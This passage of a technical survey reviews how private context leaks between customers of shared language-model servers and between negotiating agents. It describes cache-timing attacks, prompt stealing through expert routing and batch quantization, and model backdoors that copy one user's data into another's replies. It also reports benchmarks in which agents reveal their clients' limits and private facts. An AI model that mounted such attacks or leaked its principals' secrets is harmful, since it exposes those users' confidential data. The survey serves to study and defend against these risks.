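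advantage ≥ 2Φ( s√k / (2√2 · σ) ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With k = 8, a shift of 69 milliseconds and noise of 20 milliseconds, the advantage is above 0.999. To bring it down to 0.1, σ has to be about eight times the shift, or 0.55 seconds.

Addagada proposed a noise level of 20 milliseconds for KVGov, a defence tested in simulation against attackers who time only the request that hits. When Sun and Xiao added this noise to their recorded responses, hits of 1,024 tokens or more still gave attackers an advantage of about 0.99. They also tried delays drawn from an exponential distribution, which had to average 9 to 16 times the time saved by a hit to cut the advantage to 0.1. For a 1,024-token hit, that means delaying every response by an average of 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to hide a saving of 0.07 seconds. If an attacker compared the earliest responses in each group instead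 of the averages, the delays would have to average 38 times the saving.

### Any benefit a customer notices is a signal

These defences fail for a reason that Sun and Xiao turn into a theorem. Take an ordinary customer b, and let b's view be everything the service returns to b, including response times, usage counts and bills. Suppose k other accounts have sent some text x, and nobody within the provider's rate limits can tell whether a given account sent x with an advantage above ε. The argument then runs as follows:

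1. Replace x with fresh random text in the requests of one of the k accounts. This changes b's view by at most ε in total variation distance. If it changed more, b could tell whether that account had sent x, which contradicts the assumption.
2. Do the same for the other accounts, one at a time. After k replacements, b's view has changed by at most kε.
3. No other account has now sent x, so b can't be benefiting from anyone else's copy. The difference between b's original view and this one contains everything that b gained from sharing x.

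If b's benefit is measured on a scale of length R, such as a waiting time between 0 and R seconds, its average can change by at most R times the change in the view:

gain ≤ R · k · ε

If waits last up to 2 seconds and the permitted advantage ε is 0.01, customer b's average wait for a text falls by at most 20 milliseconds when one other customer has already sent it. At ε = 0, b's average wait doesn't fall at all, and only the provider benefits from the savings.

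The proof makes no assumption about what the provider knows or does about its customers' identities, but it does assume that customer b stays within the rate limits. The attacker must not be using the accounts it spies on. Answers to those accounts must have fixed lengths, and the accounts' later requests may depend on when answers arrive but not on their content. Processing time must depend on the number and length of the requests in a step and not on their content. This last condition excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the network, although the attack also worked on one of them.

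The theorem is much less restrictive for popular texts because its bound scales with k, the number of accounts that use the text. If 1,000 accounts use the same system prompt and ε is 0.001, then kε is 1 and the bound rules out nothing. A buyer's private brief has a k of 1, so sharing it has almost no benefit unless the leak is substantial. In principle, a provider could share only popular texts and reveal very little about any one customer.

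Sharing only popular texts is difficult to do safely, because an attacker can make a text look popular. An older idea from file storage is to share a text only after a secret, random number of accounts have sent it. But an attacker with enough accounts can push any text over the threshold, and one that also knows when the victim is active can detect the victim's own hit.

Sun and Xiao also prove that zero leakage is possible on a single server. The server simulates the schedule it would have followed if customers couldn't reuse each other's text. It skips the cached work but releases every response at the simulated time. This requires exact timers, reliable upper limits on how long each step can take, and answers that don't depend on what else is in the batch, which standard vLLM doesn't ensure. The provider saves electricity or uses the idle time for its own work.

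Even the provider may end up worse off under this arrangement. It knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to lengthen every step that might contain a hit, whether or not one occurs. On a server that is always processing prompts, the added time equals the saving from one 1,024-token hit after 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how accurately the provider can predict the server's speed.

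### Separate caches

The simplest secure arrangement is to keep a separate cache for each trust domain, a group of users allowed to see each other's data. In vLLM, an operator can do this by mixing a secret value, called a salt, into the first block's fingerprint, so that identical texts from different domains no longer match. Large providers generally separate caches by organisation, workspace or account. This practice spread after a 2025 audit found that customers were sharing caches.

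Separating caches by account often fails to separate roles. If one negotiation app serves both the piano buyer and the seller, their requests reach the provider under the app's single account and share a cache. Only the app knows that they are on opposite sides, so Sun and Xiao recommend that providers let whoever knows the boundaries supply a separate key for each domain.

The slowdown from separate caches depends on how much text people in different domains have in common. Chu and colleagues found that 9%, 25% and 63% of the text in three collections of prompts was reusable across users. Giving each user a separate cache lengthened the wait for the first token by 2 to 9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8 to 39% with a 70-billion-parameter model.

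### Sharing only what seems safe

Several research systems try to recover part of this loss by sharing selectively. SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, treats every new block as private until automatic detectors have checked it for personal information. CachePrune (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes individual sensitive tokens and shares the text between them. CacheSolidarity records who created each block, without examining its content. The first time another user reuses a text, it flags where the match ends, and after that only the owner can reuse the text beyond that point.

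| System | Reported performance |
|---|---|
| SafeKV | 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches per user |
| CachePrune | First token up to 4.5 times sooner than without sharing |
| CacheSolidarity | Up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than separate caches per user |

SafeKV and CachePrune protect private text only if their detectors recognize it. SafeKV's small detector model classified about 97% of short prompts correctly but only about half of longer and more complex ones, on which a much larger model reached over 90%. Like DP-Fusion's tagger, these detectors could easily miss a price limit. "Pay at most 900" contains no name, account number or address, so they would probably mark it as safe to share unless the operator had written a rule for it.

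SafeKV also monitors how customers reuse each block and makes a block private again if the pattern looks like an attack. It isn't clear what triggers this, because Chu and colleagues call an unusually high ratio of users to hits suspicious in one passage and an unusually low ratio suspicious in another. Either rule needs a pattern to react to, and Sun and Xiao's attack needs only one probe. Chu and colleagues report that SafeKV stopped over 94% of attempts on average, but the attackers in their tests timed the request that hits the cache.

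With CachePrune, the shared text around a secret can also reveal it. Wu and colleagues tested this and recovered 2.2% of the secrets exactly and 6.4% in meaning. These low rates are reassuring for names and numbers. But CachePrune still shares retrieved documents, and in Sun and Xiao's test the secret was the choice of document.

CacheSolidarity is designed to stop attackers from reconstructing a prompt piece by piece. Pennas and colleagues prove that hits and misses reveal nothing about other users' data, except when a request matches the first block of someone's text or is the first to reuse an unflagged block. They consider these exceptions rare because, in four collections of real prompts, an attacker's first guess at a secret was right only 1.5 to 5.0% of the time. But a piano seller who has narrowed the buyer's limit to two values would guess right the first time in half of cases. Sun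 and Xiao detected such first hits with an advantage of 0.98. They could also detect the flags, which show that another customer has used a block, with an advantage of at least 0.97.

Pennas and colleagues also let CacheSolidarity switch off its protection when the server is so busy that cache hits and misses take about the same time. This saves computation, but the decision relies on the response times of the requests that hit. Under load, those requests can take about as long as misses while the response times of requests queued behind them still reveal the hit, so the protection could switch off when it is needed. Sun and Xiao didn't test this feature because it is missing from the public code.

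### Isonomy's delayed release

*Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), a second paper by the same two authors, returns to the idea of delaying only the requests that hit the cache. Isonomy keeps one cache for all customers but treats every request as its own trust domain unless the sender opts into a sharing group. When a request hits, it holds the response until the request's "miss twin" would have been ready. The twin is an imaginary copy of the request that has to compute everything its group hasn't already cached. Isonomy also bases usage counts and bills on the twin, so they don't reveal the hit.

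This contradicts the earlier result unless other requests can't detect the time saved, and Isonomy assumes exactly that. Its authors define load visibility, Λ, as the advantage with which other requests can tell whether a given request was sent at all. If they can barely notice that the request exists, they can't tell whether it hit the cache:

advantage of the other requests ≤ Λ(hit) + Λ(miss)

The proof compares both cases with a third in which nobody sent the request, and assumes that other customers cannot detect the difference. This assumption is false on the single laboratory server, where a cache hit moved 16 requests forward. It is more plausible on a service with many servers and thousands of customers, and the paper's tests on commercial services found no sign that customers could detect each other's load.

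Even with this assumption, the release time is hard to get right because the twin never runs. Isonomy first works out which server the twin would have used. Cache-aware routers send a request to the server that already holds its text, so a hit can change which queue the request waits in. When the researchers used the hit's own server instead, an attacker could detect hits again.

Isonomy then has two ways to find the twin's finishing time. The prediction mode estimates it from the length of the queue and a model of how long each step takes. It releases the response at

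Z = max(Y, V)

where Y is the time at which the response is actually ready and V is the estimate plus a random margin. A hit and a miss that are both ready before V leave at the same time, so small errors in the estimate rarely show. The execution mode runs steps of the same size and shape as the twin's would have been, and fills the places that the hit left free with other customers' work where it can.

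On up to eight servers, the estimated advantage of a single probe was at most 0.07 with either mode, compared with up to 0.98 under unprotected sharing. For the longest texts (16,384 tokens), there were too few trials to rule out an advantage of around 0.2. The tests also provide little evidence about short texts. At 2,048 tokens, waits in the queue were so long that the probe's own response time revealed nothing even without protection. In a laboratory, the attack that works on short texts is the one on later requests, which Isonomy isn't designed to stop.

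The prediction mode reduces throughput very little. The table shows throughput on two servers with this mode and with a separate cache for each account, as a percentage of throughput with full sharing.

| Workload | Separate caches per account | Isonomy, prediction mode |
|---|---|---|
| Customers mostly repeat their own text | 94.5% | 98.4% |
| Customers often use the same documents | 80.2% | 97.7% |

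Isonomy did better, although it isolates every request, even from others in the same account. But customers whose requests hit the cache don't get the faster answer. On the first workload, Isonomy delayed hits by 340 milliseconds on average and misses by 19. In estimates for much larger clusters with a lot of repeated text, the prediction mode kept 85 to 86% of full sharing's throughput. The execution mode was slower than separate caches per account on both workloads, because the scheduler often couldn't find suitable work for the free slots and had to compute meaningless tokens instead.

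Customers still gain from Isonomy because the extra capacity shortens queues. By the theorem, that gain must leak some information. But it comes from the cache hits of everyone on the service, so with thousands of accounts, the total gain can be worthwhile even if each account reveals only a minute amount. A company that runs a few servers for a few dozen clients can't get a noticeable gain without a noticeable leak about at least one of them. If some of those clients are negotiating with each other, separate caches are the safer choice.

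## Experiments on requests computed in the same batch

Even if every customer has a separate cache, the processor may compute the piano seller's next word in the same batch as the buyer's 900. In exact arithmetic, an ordinary transformer's answer to one request doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch. Researchers have published three ways in which one customer's request can change another's answer in real systems: experts that accept only a limited number of tokens, number scales shared across a batch, and the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

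### Experts with limited places

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Usually each token goes to the experts that score highest for it. Expert-choice routing reverses this, so each expert takes the K tokens in the batch that score highest for it, where

K = B × L × γ / N

Here B is the number of requests in the batch, L is the length of each request in tokens, N is the number of experts, and γ is the average number of experts per token. With 32 requests of 40 tokens, eight experts and γ = 1, each expert has room for 160 tokens. If the buyer's tokens take an expert's last places, some of the seller's tokens skip that expert, and the seller's answer changes.

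*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) turned this into an attack. The attacker fills an expert until one place is left, then submits a guess at the victim's next token. If the guess is correct, it ties with the real token, and the order of the requests in the batch decides which gets the place. The attacker can detect the result in its own output. The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, one letter at a time, with about 100 queries to the shared model per letter.

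The attack needed very strong assumptions. The attacker had a copy of the model, decided where each request went in the batch, and could have the victim's message processed repeatedly alongside its own. The test model consisted of the first two layers of Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers replaced its router with an expert-choice one and rounded some of its numbers so that ties would occur. The attacker also has to consider up to 2^(layers × experts) routes through the model, which is 65,536 for the test model but about 10⁷⁷ for all 32 layers of Mixtral. Yona and colleagues called the attack infeasible against real systems.

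The first condition is a router that ranks different customers' tokens against each other, which standard routing today doesn't do. Each token selects its experts using only its own representation, as *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) explains. Expert choice, which does rank tokens against each other, suits chatbots poorly because the ranking includes later tokens that the model hasn't written yet. Ranking the current tokens of different requests would avoid that problem, but *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) warns of privacy risks when the requests come from different customers. The paper instead uses a fixed threshold for each expert. Researchers still develop expert choice for diffusion language models, which work on many tokens at once, as in *Expert-Choice Routing Enables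 Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

However, some newer systems again make tokens in a batch depend on each other, to save time. The processor has to load every expert that any token in the batch needs. According to *XShare* (2026), that is 62% of all experts for a batch of 32 tokens and 95% for a batch of 64. XShare therefore selects experts partly for the batch as a whole, and *BASE* (2026) caps the number loaded. In *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025), each token first gets its own top experts and can then also use experts already loaded for other tokens. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) even brings back limits on how many tokens each expert accepts, because discarding 12% of overflowing tokens made one version of Mixtral 85% faster. The tie attack wouldn't work unchanged on most of these systems, but in all of them a token's path depends on other people's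 requests.

### Scales shared by the whole batch

Many services save memory and time by rounding activations to 8-bit numbers, which is called quantization. The software has to decide how far apart the 256 available values should be. In dynamic quantization it does so while the model runs, from the largest and smallest activations present:

step = (max − min) / 255

If the software computes one rounding step for the entire batch, a request with unusually large activations makes the rounding coarser for every request. Suppose the seller's activations lie between −2 and 2. When the seller's request runs alone, the step is about 0.016, and a value of 0.33 becomes 0.329. If the buyer's request is in the same batch and contains an activation of 6, the step doubles and the same value becomes 0.345.

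In *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) call this leak Quantamination and survey which software allows it. Sharing one step across the batch is the default when vLLM converts a model to the 8-bit format FP8 as it runs, and in the dynamic quantization tools of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. SGLang offers it as an option. Most other 8-bit modes of vLLM and SGLang compute a separate step for each token, which closes this channel completely, as do steps fixed before deployment. Separate steps are usually more accurate and can be faster on modern processors, so providers have little reason to accept the leak.

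In the experiments, the attacker and the victim shared a batch of two. At each step, the attacker saw only the log probability of the top token in its own output. It then tried candidate tokens on its own copy of the model until one reproduced that number to within a millionth.

| Model | Victim's text | Runs finished within four hours | Tokens recovered in those runs | Candidates tried per token |
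|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 1 million parameters | Children's stories | 100 of 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories, 1 million parameters | Encyclopedia | 12 of 100 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | Encyclopedia | 96 of 100 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | Encyclopedia | 88 of 100 | 100% | 985 |

The attack tries likely tokens first, so it needs fewer guesses when the model assigns high probability to the victim's text. It depends on finding an exact match. When Foerster and colleagues tried it on image classifiers, it nearly always identified the victim's picture of a digit if that picture was among the candidates. When they removed the picture from the candidates, the attack identified the digit correctly in only 10 to 16% of cases, compared with 10% by chance.

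The attack would be much harder to use on a real chat. It reads tokens as the model writes them, and their activations depend on everything before them. In the experiments, the attacker recovered the text from its first token onward. But a buyer's reply follows a brief that the attacker hasn't seen, so the attacker's copy of the model couldn't reproduce the buyer's activations exactly. The tested models are also tiny, and a live batch may hold dozens of requests. Foerster and colleagues suggest that an attacker could fill all the other places in the batch with copies of one request, but this is difficult on a busy service.

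Noise in live services may also hide the signal. Foerster and colleagues sent the same short prompt 20 times to a Llama model through the commercial platform OpenRouter, at temperature zero, and the log probabilities of the first three tokens varied visibly. Possible causes include different processors, different software versions and undisclosed changes to sampling. An attack that relies on matches to within a millionth would probably fail there. This noise is accidental, though, and could disappear if a provider standardised its machines.

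### Proving that a model keeps requests apart

A provider can check for such leaks before it deploys a model. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* that someone who can edit a model file before deployment can add a few operations that copy one user's answer into another's. Their remedy is a program that analyses the model's computation graph (its operations and the data that flow between them) and tries to prove noninterference between the requests in a batch.

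The program gives each request a number and tracks which requests could have influenced each value in the graph. It doesn't need the full list. It only has to know whether a value depends on more than one request, so it stores the smallest and largest request numbers. When an operation combines two values, the result gets

(min₁, max₁) ⋆ (min₂, max₂) = (min(min₁, min₂), max(max₁, max₂))

If the buyer's request is number 1 and the seller's is number 2, anything computed from the buyer's data alone has the label (1, 1). The model's weights have a neutral label, which doesn't change the labels it is combined with. A maximum taken over both requests has the label (1, 2), and no later operation can reduce that label to a single request. If every part of the seller's output has the label (2, 2), the buyer's request can't have influenced it through the graph. This method applies a version of the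 join rule from information-flow control inside the model instead of around it.

Küchler and colleagues ran the program on 1,680 model files from the public site Hugging Face. It proved 361 free of leaks between requests and found leaks in 269. The leaks seem unintentional. They all came from a standard operation that computes a quantization step across the whole batch, the mechanism behind Quantamination. The other 1,050 files received neither verdict because they dropped out at earlier stages, which checked, for example, whether the model used batches and whether the program had a rule for each of its operations. The researchers deliberately chose 8-bit and 16-bit versions of models, so 269 of 1,680 is not an estimate of how common these leaks are in models generally.

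Even the largest files took less than 30 minutes to analyse, and a provider has to do this only once for each version of a model. But each proof covers a single input size, so a backdoor that activates only at another size would go undetected. The program handles only ONNX models whose data sizes are known in advance. Its proofs depend on the server sorting requests correctly and the compiler translating the graph faithfully, and they don't cover timing.

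A computation graph also doesn't specify in which order the processor adds numbers, and this order can depend on the batch.

### The order of a sum

Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, each addition rounds back to 100. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 100 and 0.8, and their sum rounds to 101.

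*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the order of addition depends on the other requests in the batch. When a graphics processor has only one request to process, it splits each long sum among several of its units so that they don't sit idle. With many requests, it computes each sum on a single unit. The same request therefore gets slightly different scores depending on how many others are processed with it. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

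These differences are easy to observe. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 3,380 benchmark questions at temperature zero. Sending the same questions in a different order changed the wording of 29% of the responses and switched 1.72% of the answers between right and wrong. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on an SGLang server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

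However, this appears to be by far the weakest route for leaking confidential context. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request's rounding depends on how the processor groups its sums, not on the numbers in other requests. An observer might learn that the server is busy or that someone is having a long conversation. Briefs with limits of 900 and 800 have the same length, so they produce batches of the same shape unless the limit also changes the length of the buyer's replies. These experiments measured whether answers were reproducible, and none tried to read a secret.

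### What batch-invariant kernels cost

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Zhao and colleagues call a kernel F batch-invariant if equal inputs always give equal outputs, whatever the size of the batch and the position in it:

if xᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ

Here X and X′ are batches of n and m requests. Such kernels add numbers in the same order every time, so they can't adapt to the batch. vLLM and SGLang both offer modes that use them. With vLLM's mode, all 3,380 texts stayed exactly the same when Rane reordered the questions.

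Deterministic output can reduce throughput substantially. Gond and colleagues ran ten requests on SGLang and added one that needed deterministic output. All 11 then had to use the slower kernels, and throughput was about 415 tokens per second, compared with 931 when all 11 ran normally, a drop they put at 56%. In longer runs of 4,096 requests, the loss was 24 to 36%.

Other methods get the same answers with less overhead. Gond and colleagues let requests run normally, then replay the new tokens in groups of fixed size and correct any that differ. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and pad all later batches to one size. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant but that the engine switches between them depending on the batch, so they fix the few values that determine which kernel it uses. The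 table gives the time per token or per run relative to the same engine's standard mode, which is set to 1.

| Measured by | Batch-invariant modes or kernels | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|
| Gond and colleagues | 2.2 | 1.02, with one deterministic request in 11 |
| Zhao and colleagues, one step with 32 requests | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| *BlockLock* | More than 2 | 1.05 to 1.07 |
| Xin and colleagues | 1.67 to 10.3 | 1.04 to 1.17 |
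| Rane, small model on one processor | 1.04 | Not tested |

The high overhead is probably due more to immature software than to batch invariance itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole system and reports minimal overhead. The model's developers had to write new kernels for attention and matrix multiplication to achieve this.

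Gond and colleagues' method has the least overhead when only a few customers ask for deterministic answers. That suits someone who wants to reproduce a test, but it doesn't help much with confidentiality. Protecting the buyer means the seller's answers must not depend on the buyer's request, so the seller would have to use the deterministic mode. A seller who wants to spy would not ask for it. A provider that wants confidentiality from these methods therefore has to apply them to every customer.

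Batch-invariant kernels also don't close the other two routes. Xin and colleagues' guarantee holds only if each answer mathematically depends on its own request alone, which isn't true if each expert can take only a limited number of tokens or if the batch shares a quantization step. A provider would have to remove those features before the guarantee could apply.

### What Vosti proves

Even in a mode called "batch-invariant", a request's results can depend on the other requests in its batch. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the complete next-token scores that a request received alone and in different batches. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave identical scores in all 296 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, it did so in only 193 or 242, depending on the attention software. One cause was a kernel that used the length of the longest conversation in the batch to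 set how all of them were processed.

Cache reuse can also change scores, because a later computation may add the numbers in a different order from the first. In vLLM's standard mode, only 3 of 14 comparisons matched when a request reused a cached prefix.

Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that this can't happen. Their definition of determinism compares any two runs of the engine with the same model and set-up. If a request in one run has the same prompt and initial random state as a request in the other, both must get bit-for-bit identical scores and identical tokens at every position that both reach, even if the other requests in the two runs are completely different.

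The proof has two parts. The first concerns the engine and rests on the claim that every key and value stored in the cache equals what the model would compute afresh from the same preceding tokens. This is trivially true of an empty cache. Qin and colleagues prove that each step of the engine keeps it true, even when the engine shares, deletes or recomputes entries, so it always holds. Vosti finds cached text by a fingerprint but then compares the actual tokens, so two texts with the same fingerprint can't get mixed up.

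The second part concerns the kernels. For each kernel, a program compares a run with a request alone to a run with the same request in a batch. It proves that both runs perform the same operations in the same order on the request's data, whatever else the batch contains.

Together, these parts make the seller's scores depend only on the seller's own text. This ensures noninterference between tenants for everything a customer can read in an answer, and it satisfies an assumption that the proofs for the LLMbda calculus make about the server. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched.

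Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but processed prompts more slowly. Overall, it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both engines' standard modes. It runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which excludes many of the largest systems. Users also have to trust the compiler, the hardware and the link between the two parts of the proof. The attention proof assumes that certain numbers never overflow, but Vosti doesn't check this while it runs.

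Identical answers can still arrive at different times. The definition doesn't require the engine to answer, so an engine that delayed the seller's reply whenever the buyer's limit was above 850 would satisfy it. Qin and colleagues explicitly exclude timing and the order of service. Vosti shares cached prefixes between requests, so without separate caches it would presumably be vulnerable to the timing attacks on shared caches. But it could help with Sun and Xiao's design for a server without timing leaks, which requires answers that don't depend on the rest of the batch.

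## Simulated negotiations, debates and group assistants

The buyer's agent can tell the seller about the buyer's limit of 900 even if the server keeps every request separate. Researchers study how often such leaks happen by giving models private information and letting them talk to one another. In these simulations, the seller's side could learn the limit because the buyer's agent states it, because the agent's offers level off just below it, or because the software around the agents copies the buyer's brief into a message or a shared memory. Each kind of leak needs a different remedy, but many studies count only one kind or add several together.

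### Agents that state their secrets

Some agents reveal their client's price limit. In *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), 17 open-weight models each negotiated for a client over refunds, medical bills, private sales and similar matters. Each model knew the worst terms its client would accept, and stated this limit to the other side in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

Liu also measured the effect of disclosing a limit in a single sentence. The opponent in this benchmark is a script that offers exactly the limit once the agent states it, and never improves that offer. A rule-based agent got on average 70% of the best achievable gain when it didn't disclose its limit, and nothing when it added one sentence stating it. Language models usually bargain less aggressively than this script. Liu notes that they often fail to exploit a limit disclosed to them, and in Anthropic's market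 the seller that saw a buyer's 100-dollar budget asked for only 75 dollars.

Secrets are harder to keep when they matter to a shared task. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) describes 200 negotiations between three to seven agents, on topics such as budgets and university admissions. The agents share a goal but have private reasons and constraints, and they have ten rounds to agree on one proposal. In one setting, the prompt listed each agent's secrets and the penalties for revealing them. In the other, the agents had to work out what was sensitive. GPT-5 read each conversation and judged, for every secret, whether a reader could infer it and whether the agent had revealed it partly or in full.

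| Model | Secrets revealed, agents not told what is secret | Secrets revealed, agents told | Revealed in full, agents told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

The explicit instructions helped only a little. Most of the leaks were hints. For example, in one negotiation about power supply, an official's agent mentioned "urgent pressures" that came from a confidential construction project.

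Some of this leakage may have been unavoidable. Juneja and colleagues made sure that every task has a solution if all the agents know each other's private information, but not that the agents could find one without sharing that information. Models that revealed more private information also tended to satisfy more of the task's requirements. Few negotiations succeeded. Agents running on GPT-4 agreed on a proposal in at most 13.5% of tasks, and agents running on Claude Opus 4.1 or Llama 4 Maverick never agreed on one.

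Agents also volunteer facts that a task doesn't require. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents the memories of a different invented person, about 147 facts per person, and had one agent contact the other for a particular purpose. GPT-5 had labelled which facts were appropriate to share for each purpose, following contextual integrity. In one conversation, an agent applying for a loan to pay for an adoption told the lender about its client's sobriety.

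Over six turns, Llama 3.1 8B stated in full 0.9% of the facts that were inappropriate to share, and Qwen3 4B in its reasoning mode stated 4.0%. But Llama was less useful, sharing about 26% of the facts the task required, compared with 41% for Qwen. None of the seven open models combined high usefulness with low leakage.

Qwen3 4B's leak rate rose from 1.6% in one-turn conversations to 4.9% in six-turn conversations, and an instruction to respect privacy reduced the six-turn rate to 2.8%. For the larger Qwen3 8B, the rate stayed at 2.4%. In the six-turn conversations, most models leaked the most in the first two turns, so ending a conversation early would prevent only some of the leaks.

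### A larger audience

Secrets are harder to keep in a group chat than in a private one. Ruzzetti and colleagues tested this by building 562 simulated conversations for the workplace assistant described earlier. Each ends with a colleague asking a question that the assistant can answer without giving the private reason behind the answer. For example, it can say that its user can't take on extra work without saying that the user is ill.

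The researchers told the model either that the whole group would see its reply or that only the colleague who had asked would see it. In both cases, the prompt specified who shouldn't receive the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14% of private replies and 27% of group replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10% and 23%. The five smaller open models leaked in 57 to 70% of group replies. Four of them leaked more often in groups than in private, while Llama 3.1 8B leaked in slightly over 60% of replies in both settings.

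Ruzzetti and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to track who may know what. The wording of the note may also have contributed. In private conversations, the note was a simple instruction to avoid the subject with this recipient. In groups, it listed the participants who shouldn't know, and the assistant had to infer that any reply would reach them. Existing privacy defences only partly reduced the leaks and made the replies less useful.

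### Secrets that a system passes along

A secret can also spread inside a system without reaching the person the system is talking to. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested this with 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical task came with 29 private fields, of which the agents needed only three. Scheduling an appointment, for instance, requires a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. Five models did each task both as a single agent and as a pair, with a coordinator delegating work to a second agent. A run counted as a leak if an unneeded field appeared anywhere, quoted or paraphrased.

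| Where an unneeded field appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between the agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory contained a leak. Someone who checked only the output would miss about 60% of the runs with a leak and conclude that adding an agent had improved privacy. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that an output check misses, but it is a share of all runs.

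Messages between agents leaked about as often without an attack as with one, so attacks don't explain these rates. In the half of tasks that involved no attack, messages leaked in 69.3% of runs, compared with 70.6% and 66.3% under attacks of two strengths.

The 68.8% figure combines what the model wrote with what the software forwarded by default. El Yagoubi and colleagues largely blame the software. In CrewAI, a popular framework for building teams of agents, messages carry the full context of a task, and MetaGPT shows every agent's messages to all the others. But the model matters too, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's messages leaked in 28.1% of runs and Mistral Large's in 96.2%.

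All the agents in these tasks work for the same organisation, so a leak usually means that a colleague received too much information. The same design would do far more harm in an app where one coordinator serves both the buyer and the seller of the piano. If the coordinator writes both briefs into a shared memory, the seller's agent can read the buyer's 900 there, even if the buyer's agent never discloses it.

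Filters work only where the operator installs them. In a smaller test without attacks, a filter on the final output reduced leaks in that output from 48% to 1% but did not reduce internal leaks. A prototype filter on messages and memory reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The labels described earlier would reduce internal leaks more systematically, because they stay with a secret when an agent rewrites it.

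### What the other agents come to believe

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured what listeners learn, rather than searching messages for secrets. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 time slots and have to arrange five three-person meetings. The calendars are mostly full, so the agents often have to move errands, which carries a penalty. After each meeting, the software asked every agent how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed, and kept the answers out of the later conversation.

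The leakage score adds up all belief changes toward the truth, counting a complete change about one slot as 1, then subtracts 5 to allow for communication that the task requires. When moving any errand carried the same penalty, the average score ranged from 5.3 for Llama 4 Maverick to 19.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In these games, the seven models never revealed what an appointment was for, although some calendars included entries such as a visit to an eating disorder clinic. They did reveal when their users were busy, which a judge looking only for disclosed reasons would have missed. Much of this leakage comes from negotiating at all, because an agent that proposes Tuesday at ten reveals that its user is probably free then or could be. The first agent to speak about a meeting leaked 4.7 slots, compared with 3.8 for the others, but its penalty for moved errands was about the same.

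Withholding information can also hurt the group. In games where errands differed in cost, GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints in 6.3% of messages, compared with 29.2% for the other models. It had a low leakage score of 4.6 but the highest avoidable costs. An agent can leak little and still keep avoidable costs low, as Llama 4 Maverick did with a leakage score of 3.5 and the lowest avoidable costs.

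CalBench also includes simple programs that exchange fixed types of messages, which show the trade-off between privacy and scheduling more clearly. With equal costs, a program that sends everyone's full list of costs to one organiser scheduled every meeting. A program that answers only yes or no to each proposed slot leaked almost nothing but scheduled 62% of meetings, and the most private program scheduled 46%. The language models scheduled 77 to 93%, but their leakage scores aren't comparable with the programs' scores, which the researchers computed directly from the messages.

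The models' scores depend on what the agents themselves report, and a second judge that read the messages found more leakage than the agents had reported. But the score also assumes that an agent initially considers each slot equally likely to be free or busy. Since most slots are busy, an agent could move toward the truth just by guessing "busy" more often.

### What a judge of the text will miss

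The rates in these studies count different things.

| Study | What the rate counts | Whether implied secrets count |
|---|---|---|
| Liu | Negotiations in which the agent states its limit | No |
| Juneja and colleagues | Secrets revealed | Yes, if the judge can infer them |
| Sharma and colleagues | Inappropriate facts stated in full | No |
| Ruzzetti and colleagues | Replies that reveal private information | Only if the reply strongly implies them |
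| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Runs with at least one unneeded field | Only as paraphrases |
| Zou and colleagues | Changes in other agents' beliefs | Yes |

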